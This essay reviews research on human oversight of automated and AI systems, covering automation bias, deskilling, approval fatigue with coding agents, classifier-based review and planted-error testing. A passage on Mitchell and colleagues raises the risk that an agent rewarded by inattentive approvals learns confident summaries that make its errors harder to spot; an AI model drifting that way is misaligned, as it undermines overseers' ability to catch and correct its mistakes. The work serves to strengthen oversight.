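A fair test of human overrides would count every override and every case where people accepted the system's output. A hospital could do this with thousands of diagnoses and estimate both *c* and *f*. The record for nuclear early warning contains false alarms that people rightly dismissed but no real attacks, so it provides some evidence about *c* but none about *f*.

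## Complacency, automation bias and loss of skill

In the override formula, *c* is the share of a system's errors that a reviewer overturns. To overturn an error, she has to check the output, recognise the mistake and trust her own judgement over the system's. Suppose a system makes 100 errors. She checks 50 of them, would recognise 40 of those if she judged the cases by herself, and sticks to her judgement in 30 of the 40. So *c* is 30 percent.

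A person overseeing an AI system can miss its errors for several reasons. Automation complacency means checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Deskilling means losing the ability to judge the case.

A hospital that counts only the missed errors can't tell which of these it has, so may spend money on the wrong remedy. If this reviewer checked everything, she would catch 60 errors. If she never gave in to the system but still checked only half its outputs, she would catch 40. If more training let her recognise every error she looked at, she would catch only 37 or 38.

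### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on industrial plants and aircraft but reported no experiment of its own. Once designers have automated everything they can, people still have to watch for faults and take over when the automation can't cope. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

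After about half an hour, people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An operator also has trouble judging a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than she does. She can't check each decision as the computer makes it, so she can only ask whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. It may also require more skill than usual, because the operator takes over when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned the work by running plants by hand, and that their successors would not have this experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems, where operators rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

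### Watching a system that seldom fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured how well people watch an automated system when they have other work to do. Volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered the plane and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. When the system missed a fault, they were supposed to step in.

For some volunteers, the system caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5 percent or about 56 percent. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Volunteers with the changing system noticed about 82 percent of the faults it missed, while those with a constant system noticed about 33 percent.

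In a second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied. The poor results in the first experiment therefore can't be due to failures being too hard to detect. People who also had to steer and manage fuel seem to have given the gauges less attention once the system had settled into a steady pattern.

Complacency differs from the lapse of attention that Bainbridge described, which comes from watching a dull display for too long. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, an article about pilots, also separates the two, and notes that people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. An operator who underestimates it could be fully alert and still not check the system.

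People are more watchful when a system is less reliable, though not as watchful as they would be without it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

### When rare checking is rational

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures don't prove complacency. An operator with several tasks can't watch everything at once and should look less often at whatever seldom fails. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds, and the operator's other tasks make it best to check that gauge every 40 seconds. The operator will miss three quarters of the faults despite dividing attention as well as possible.

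To call her complacent, we first need to know how often she ought to check. Suppose a system's output is wrong with probability *p*, a check catches a share *s* of the errors, and a missed error does harm *L*. If a check costs *k*, it is worth making when

*psL* > *k*

For example, suppose a check costs a pharmacy $2 of staff time and catches 80 percent of errors, and a missed error costs $1,000. Checking pays if the system is wrong more than once in 400 prescriptions. If it is wrong once in 10,000, a pharmacist who approves every prescription unchecked will miss every error but isn't being complacent. But if a missed error costs $100,000, checking pays above one error in 40,000, and approving everything unchecked would be reckless at the same error rate of one in 10,000.

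Moray later called operators complacent if they check less often than the best rate, sceptical if they check more often, and "eutactic" (from the Greek for well ordered) if they check at that rate.

The error rate alone doesn't explain the flight-simulator results. The changing system was, on average, more reliable than one of the constant systems and less reliable than the other. If volunteers had checked according to the average error rate, those using the changing system should have performed somewhere between the two constant groups, but they did much better than both. One could still defend the volunteers by arguing that checking is more useful when reliability keeps changing, because each check also shows whether the system is currently reliable.

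*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates an optimal checking strategy for a similar simulation and applies it to earlier data. In this model, the best strategy doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. People using automation whose reliability was constant and high strayed further from that strategy, so their monitoring was less efficient. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is inconsistent with complacency, according to the article. If growing trust had caused the inefficiency, we would expect their monitoring to get worse.

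Another way to set a standard is to count the readings a person would need to verify the system's diagnosis, then record how many of them she looks at. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues did this in a 2008 experiment with a simulated life-support system. This method measures checking directly, so nobody is blamed for missing a fault she had little chance of seeing.

People can also have good reasons to put in less effort when they use AI. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues found that people worked less hard when the AI made a confident prediction. Those were the cases best left to the AI, and much of the effort people saved probably would not have improved the results.

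Rational neglect is risky because *p* can change. If the pharmacist checks nothing because the system used to be wrong once in 10,000 prescriptions, she won't find out that an update has made it wrong once in 100. If a system can get worse, somebody has to keep checking a sample of its outputs, even if no single check seems worthwhile.

### Errors of omission and commission

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had eighty students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Half of them also had a computer that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not always right.

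On six occasions the computer failed to announce an event that the gauges showed. Students without a computer responded to 97 percent of these events, and students with one responded to 59 percent. Missing a problem because the system did not report it is an error of omission. On six other occasions the computer gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students made an error of commission by following it 65 percent of the time.

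Complacency can lead to errors of omission, since a person who relies on alerts may stop checking the gauges herself. It less easily explains errors of commission, because she may have read the gauges and still obeyed the computer.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the research, that complacency and automation bias both come largely from how people allocate attention. When several tasks compete, people move their attention away from the automated one. Some people look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows, so a record of their eye movements would make them seem careful. Others notice that the instrument contradicts the automation but discount the contradiction.

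Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. In their account, the boundary between complacency and automation bias is less sharp than the definitions suggest. But it still matters whether someone failed to look or looked and then deferred to the system. For example, a rule that makes reviewers open a scan will help only if they had been failing to look.

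### Radiologists with false suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, mentioned earlier, shows how much incorrect advice can mislead specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

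| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced group resisted them more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got most of those scans wrong. The gap between the columns is larger than the harm done by bad advice, because correct suggestions will also have helped some radiologists reach a rating they would otherwise have missed.

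The experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in clinics, because no patient depended on the ratings and three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, a much higher error rate than that of the AI systems hospitals use. It does show that training in the subject isn't enough to protect a reader from a wrong suggestion.

AI can also lead readers into errors of omission by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which the same ten NHS breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

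Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough either. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases with a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

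### Do people defer more to a machine than to a colleague?

Wrong advice from a person misleads people too. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to follow advice when unsure.

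Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed most of the uncertainty by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers already labelled correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, where the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while others saw one with a single correct answer, where the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers then asked the teachers for their own mark.

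When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points away from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.58 points away if they thought an AI had. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the gap due to the AI label was 0.3 points, or 22 percent. When the mark was too lenient, the teachers' marks were nearly 2 points away from the fair mark on average, and the label made no statistically significant difference.

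These teachers could work out the right mark by counting, so lack of skill doesn't explain the errors. Most of the error doesn't depend on the AI label. Teachers who accepted the 5 would have been 3 points out, and those who thought a colleague had given it were out by nearly half that much. The AI label increased the error modestly, and only when the mark was harsh.

There is only weak evidence for Goulas and colleagues' view that teachers let harsh AI marks stand mainly because they saw the AI as competent. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks, although the gap was smaller for harsh ones. They also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so a teacher who had left a mark alone might have rated its source more highly to justify her decision. Goulas and colleagues themselves call the analysis suggestive.

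They also found that the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not on the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology make better overseers.

### A heart-sound classifier that got worse

In most of these experiments, the system's error rate stayed the same or varied without an overall trend. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system deteriorates. They recruited 48 people, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. Half gave their own answer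 before seeing the advice, but answering first did not improve accuracy overall.

The participants read that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in testing. The researchers had in fact edited its advice so that it got worse after every ten recordings:

| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 11 to 20 | 60% | Above the AI's, below that of unaided participants |
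| 21 to 30 | 50% | Above the AI's, below that of unaided participants |
| 31 to 40 | 0% | 58.3% |

In the last ten, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken. The unaided figures come from the 24 people who answered before seeing the advice. Their unaided accuracy did not change significantly over the experiment, so harder recordings don't explain the decline.

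The override formula shows that these people accepted too much bad advice at the end and rejected too much good advice at the start. At the end, when the AI was always wrong, they could be right only by rejecting its advice, so *c* was 58 percent and they accepted 42 percent of its errors. At the start, when the AI was right nine times out of ten, they must have rejected between about 10 and 21 percent of its correct answers to reach 81.5 percent accuracy. They had trouble telling good advice from bad and weren't simply too trusting.

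Schlicker and colleagues note that oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone or, less strictly, if they do no worse than the person alone. When the AI was at its best, participants working with it did not do better than the AI alone. Once it had deteriorated, they did better than the AI alone but worse than they would have done without it.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether they had noticed changes. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

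A decline like this is hard to notice because a reviewer sees her disagreements with the AI rather than its errors. Suppose a physician is right about 75 percent of heart sounds, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is 90 percent accurate, she will disagree with it on about 3 recordings in 10. If its accuracy falls to 60 percent, its errors quadruple, but she will disagree with it on only 4 or 5 in 10. Many of the earlier disagreements came from her own mistakes, and she can't tell from the disagreements alone who was wrong.

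She may then blame herself. The participants who answered first became less confident in their unaided answers as the AI got worse, even though those answers remained as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led people to doubt their own judgement.

The AI's accuracy always fell in the same order and within a single session, whereas real failures may be subtler or intermittent. Each row of the table is based on only ten recordings. The study also cannot separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last ten recordings from the effect of the mismatched pictures.

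Clinicians have also missed failures of this kind in practice. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time has no good way to discover such rates. The hospital or the developer has to measure them by collecting the outcomes of many patients.

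### Out-of-the-loop performance

Even a skilled person who notices a failure may be slow to deal with it because she has lost track of what is going on. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995 with volunteers who made navigation decisions for a car journey, some by themselves and some with an expert system at different levels of automation. When the system failed, those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had decided for themselves. The full-automation group had seen the relevant information but understood it less well, probably because they had been receiving decisions rather than working them out.

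Losing track of a situation is different from deskilling. A good driver who wakes up in the passenger seat still knows how to drive, and can do it well once she has had time to find out where the car is and how fast it is going. Someone who hasn't driven for ten years may know exactly where the car is and still handle it badly.

Both problems can occur in the same accident. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand with inconsistent speed readings. They stalled the plane and did not recognise the stall, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators cited both the crew's failure to understand the situation and their lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude.

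AI agents make it harder for users to keep track of what a system is doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how an agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than its user can read them, and repeatedly interrupts her for permission. Users come to approve these requests without paying attention, a habit known as approval fatigue. Even experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. OpenAI's audits of programming benchmarks found that incomplete work can pass tests.

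### Colonoscopy without the AI

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors, a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. These doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, but the doctors still did some procedures without it. The researchers compared those unaided procedures with those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

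Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

The study was not randomised, and something besides the AI may have changed between the two periods. The later patients might have had fewer adenomas, or the season might have mattered. A comparison group of similar centres that did not introduce AI would have helped to rule out such explanations. Sánchez searched for studies of unaided performance after exposure to AI and found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

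Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They could have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less carefully when the AI was off. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without the AI, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Three months of data aren't enough to tell which happened.

A loss of this size would not justify giving up the AI. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, similar systems raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If that share falls by 6 points when doctors used to the AI work without it, detection still improves overall as long as the AI is on for more than roughly 30 to 40 percent of procedures. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different clinics.

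But that calculation covers the doctor and the AI together. If the doctor is there to catch the growths that the AI misses, she needs the ability that seems to have declined. A clinic could detect more adenomas while its doctors became less useful as a check on the AI.

### Learning to code with an assistant

People can also fail to gain a skill in the first place. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised experiment published by the AI company Anthropic. Fifty-two software developers, most of them early in their careers, completed programming tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and all then took a quiz on the library without help.

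The developers with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is what a reviewer of AI-written code most needs to do. Those who worked by hand ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some developers with the assistant did well on the quiz, especially those who asked it to explain ideas. But they chose how to use it, so they may already have been keener or more able. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the others would have caught up with more practice.

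Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, but it concerns people who had not yet learned a skill, like the successors Bainbridge worried about, rather than people losing one. A company could keep its experienced reviewers in good practice and still have no skilled replacements when they retire.

### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer":

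1. To oversee an AI agent well, a person has to know the work, pay attention, understand what the agent is doing and be willing to question it.
2. People keep these abilities by using them, and someone who hands her work to an agent uses them less.
3. The person who oversees an agent is usually also the person who uses it.
4. Therefore, the longer she oversees agents, the worse she becomes at it.

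Much of the evidence that AI use erodes skill concerns people who let AI do a task for them, such as writing an essay, rather than people who check its work. It is therefore doubtful that the findings apply to overseers. An accountant who recalculates a sample of an agent's figures each week is overseeing it and practising at the same time. Handing over all the work would erode her skill, but she can oversee the agent without doing that.

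The conclusion also combines problems that last for different lengths of time. A tired reviewer can recover overnight, and one who has lost track can catch up by reading the agent's log, but lost expertise may take months to rebuild. Evidence that people stop reading approval requests after an hour doesn't show that they have become permanently worse at judging them.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The experiments so far don't settle whether people will adapt. The heart-sound study covered 40 recordings in one session, and adapting to a new tool could take months. But people can adapt only if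 they find out when they were wrong, and many reviewers never learn of their mistakes.

One reviewer's complacency could also affect what an agent shows to everyone else who has to check it. If developers train the agent on users' approvals, a tired user who approves a confident summary without reading it rewards the agent for confident summaries. The agent may then produce more of them, which makes its work easier to skim and its errors harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't demonstrate it in a real system.

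## What makes human review effective

Suppose two benefits offices each have people check every decision an AI system makes. In one, the reviewers overturn 60 percent of the wrong decisions and 1 percent of the right ones. In the other, they approve everything. Both offices can truthfully claim that a human reviews every case, but only the first office's reviewers prevent any mistakes.

The effectiveness of human review therefore depends on the share of errors that reviewers correct (*c* in the override formula), the share of correct outputs that they overturn (*f*), and the cost of their time. The number of completed reviews doesn't measure any of these.

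How good the results need to be depends on what the office wants from its reviewers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person also notices wrong outputs while the system seems to be working. A nurse who can take over when an insulin pump stops may still be poor at spotting a wrong dose while the pump is running. In synergy, the person and the system perform better together than either would alone.

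### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applicants it may be enough that she can disregard its advice. She lacks this power if the button is broken or if her organisation ignores her objections by default.
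- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the system, the risks and the likely effects of stepping in.
- Self-control: she can decide what to do and then do it. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars may fail this condition because the job is so dull that her mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a reviewer meets these conditions. Sterz and colleagues count her knowledge as sufficient if it lets her achieve her objectives, which we may only learn from her results. The conditions are more useful for working out why a review failed. The physicians in the heart-sound study, for example, had causal power because they could reject any of the AI's advice, but they lacked sufficient epistemic access because the only accuracy figure they had was an outdated 96 percent.

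Gaube and colleagues split the conditions into more practical questions: whether the right information is available, whether the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly, whether she can intervene, and whether any intervention would work in time. They turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people shared responsibility for oversight and that each might leave a problem to the other.

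Good intentions also depend on what an organisation rewards. A reviewer with a target for cases per hour has a reason to approve quickly, even if she has instructions to be careful. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Making reviewers give their own answer before they see the AI's answer can stop them from simply adopting the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think.

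*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three forcing steps on 199 people recruited online. The participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In some rounds people had no AI, and in others they saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the rounds with a forcing step, they had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

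| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing steps more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, although people given these steps still did much worse than people without AI. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so accuracy when the AI was right must have fallen, from about 72 to 67 percent judging by the table.

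The three forcing steps didn't differ significantly, so a short wait may work as well as deciding first. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often find the most effective forcing steps frustrating.

In the heart-sound study, deciding before seeing the AI's advice seems to have made physicians less accurate, though Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help. In the last ten recordings, when the AI was always wrong, physicians who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the advice first. Each group had only 24 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises research on this question, also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which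 three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

The task may explain the difference. Someone who looks carefully at a picture of a meal can see the rice that the AI missed. But a physician who listens to a heart again may be no surer than before, so she has little reason to prefer her own answer to the AI's.

Recording a doctor's diagnosis before they see the AI's advice can be useful even if it doesn't improve the final diagnosis. It gives the hospital a record of how well its doctors diagnose without help, and it keeps them in practice at doing so. However, every case then takes as long as an unaided diagnosis, plus the time to consider the AI's advice.

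### Explanations, warnings and confidence scores

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments that fit this finding. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions the most, and partial ones helped less. In both tasks, people can use an explanation to check the answer. If an AI lists the length of each road on its route, a reviewer can add them up, but she has little to check if it explains that a patient is at high risk because of "a concerning pattern of symptoms".

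An easier measure is to warn reviewers that the AI can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical context in which warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's biases. But a general warning doesn't identify which outputs are wrong, and if it makes reviewers doubt everything, *f* will rise along with *c*.

A confidence score is more specific because it points to particular cases. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version in which the AI displayed its confidence whenever it was uncertain, but people did no better with it than with an explanation alone. People find it hard to combine a confidence score with their own evidence, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did, so the score may be more useful for deciding which cases they should see.

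### Planted errors

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. An organisation can test its reviewers the same way, by planting known errors among the AI's outputs and counting how many they catch, as long as it removes the missed ones before they cause harm. This measures *c* directly, without waiting years for a diagnosis or a default.

A precise figure requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 85 percent. If she catches 140 out of 200, the range narrows to about 63 to 76 percent. The organisation should also include outputs it knows are correct, so that it can measure *f* too.

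Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss planted errors could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that such measures lose their value once they become targets. If managers use the scores to decide promotions, reviewers will learn what planted errors look like and may get better at finding those but not real ones.

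### When output grows faster than the number of reviewers

AI can produce work much faster than people can carefully check it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before accepting.

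The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. Humans reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

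Unreviewed code grew more than these percentages show, because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have done the same amount of detailed review while the amount of code grew. Some approvals without comment may also have followed a careful reading.

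The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise, so there is no sign that quality suddenly collapsed. He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, incidents and later maintenance problems. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, so its output probably grew more than a typical company's would.

Evidence on whether people review AI-assisted code less often is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people. Among "fleet operators", a group with much more automated output, the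 review rate fell below 30 percent, but it had been only about 50 percent before AI tools were in use.

Extra volume is hard to absorb because it leaves reviewers less time for each item. Suppose five reviewers each work six hours a day, for a total of 1,800 minutes. With 180 items a day, they can spend 10 minutes on each. If volume rises tenfold and the staff stays the same, they have one minute per item. Suppose also that 5 percent of items are wrong, that a 10-minute check catches 80 percent of errors, and that a one-minute check catches 10 percent.

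| Items per day | What the reviewers do | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | Check everything for 10 minutes | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,800 | Check everything for 1 minute | 9 | 81 |
| 1,800 | Check a random 180 for 10 minutes | 7.2 | 82.8 |
| 1,800 | Check the 180 most suspicious for 10 minutes | 36 | 54 |

The last row assumes that a program can pick out a tenth of the items containing half the errors. This is much better than skimming everything, but the reviewers still miss 30 times as many errors as before. To get back to 1.8 missed errors a day, the office would need more staff, quicker checks or a system that makes fewer mistakes.

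### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents that write code can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones, though they may also reject plans because they want something different.

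To test how closely people read requests they are asked to approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers had caught six of the 116 it allowed. If each tester had reviewed whatever the classifier let through, and had been no more careful than before, the classifier and testers together would have blocked 89.6 percent, barely more than the classifier alone.

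Anthropic sells the product and published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting a real project. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands its classifier blocked in this test.

Developers often avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, an option that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as unsafe in most situations. For these users, the realistic alternative to auto mode's classifier is no review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its results suggest that people would review these changes better if they hadn't already approved 50 routine commands.

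### Choosing which cases people see

Anthropic's classifier selects which actions need attention, so people see fewer of them. Sterz and colleagues describe a statistical method for this, called conformal prediction. The system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, limiting people to this set made the final decisions more accurate.

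The 95 percent is an average over cases like those used to set up the method, so it may not hold for a new kind of patient. In the other 5 percent of cases, the set doesn't include the right answer, so a person who can choose only from the set can't correct the system. If such a set contains only one answer, nobody sees the case.

To find such errors, people also need to check a random sample of the cases the system handles alone. If they check 300 cases and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, provided they would have noticed any errors.

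Another approach is to send people the cases with the highest stakes, but these can be hard to identify. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about policing, gives the example of an AI-written incident summary that looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to act on a concern about somebody's safety. A police force that let summaries through unchecked because they seemed low-risk would miss this high-stakes case.

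### Does checking use up the time that AI saves?

Relins and Birks also argue that police forces can't have both the full time savings of general-purpose AI and meaningful human review. By general-purpose AI they mean systems built on models that will attempt any task someone can describe in words. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A narrow AI system gives a limited output, such as a score for how closely two faces match. An officer can add what she knows about the case without redoing the comparison.
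2. A general-purpose system writes the analysis that she would otherwise have written, such as a summary of the evidence.
3. To find a mistake in that analysis, she must already know the right one or work it out.
4. If she can do this, she didn't need the system. If she can't, a proper check means redoing the work.
5. Therefore, she can save time only by reviewing less carefully.

The third step fails when an answer is easier to check than to find. An officer may need an hour to find the moment in a long recording when a suspect mentions a car. If the AI gives her the timestamp, she can check it in a minute.

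The fourth step leaves out the time it takes to write. An officer who has just interviewed a witness knows what the witness said, but might need 40 minutes to write it up. She could read the system's draft in five minutes and notice most of the mistakes, so the system would save her time even though she already knew the right answer.

We can put this more exactly. Suppose a task takes *D* minutes by hand, a proper check takes *V* minutes, and the reviewer has to redo a share *r* of the outputs from scratch. On average, AI with review takes *V* + *rD* minutes, so it saves time when

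*V* < (1 − *r*)*D*

If an officer takes an hour to write a summary and has to redo one in five of the AI's drafts, using the AI saves time as long as checking each draft takes less than 48 minutes. With a 10-minute check, she spends an average of 22 minutes per summary and saves 38. But if she wasn't at the interview and has to spend 50 minutes going through the recording, the average is 62 minutes, two minutes more than writing the summary herself.

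How long a check takes also depends on the kind of error. The officer can check a quotation in a summary just by finding it in the transcript, but she may have to read the whole transcript to be sure that the summary leaves out nothing important. A quick check can therefore catch invented statements but miss an omitted alibi.

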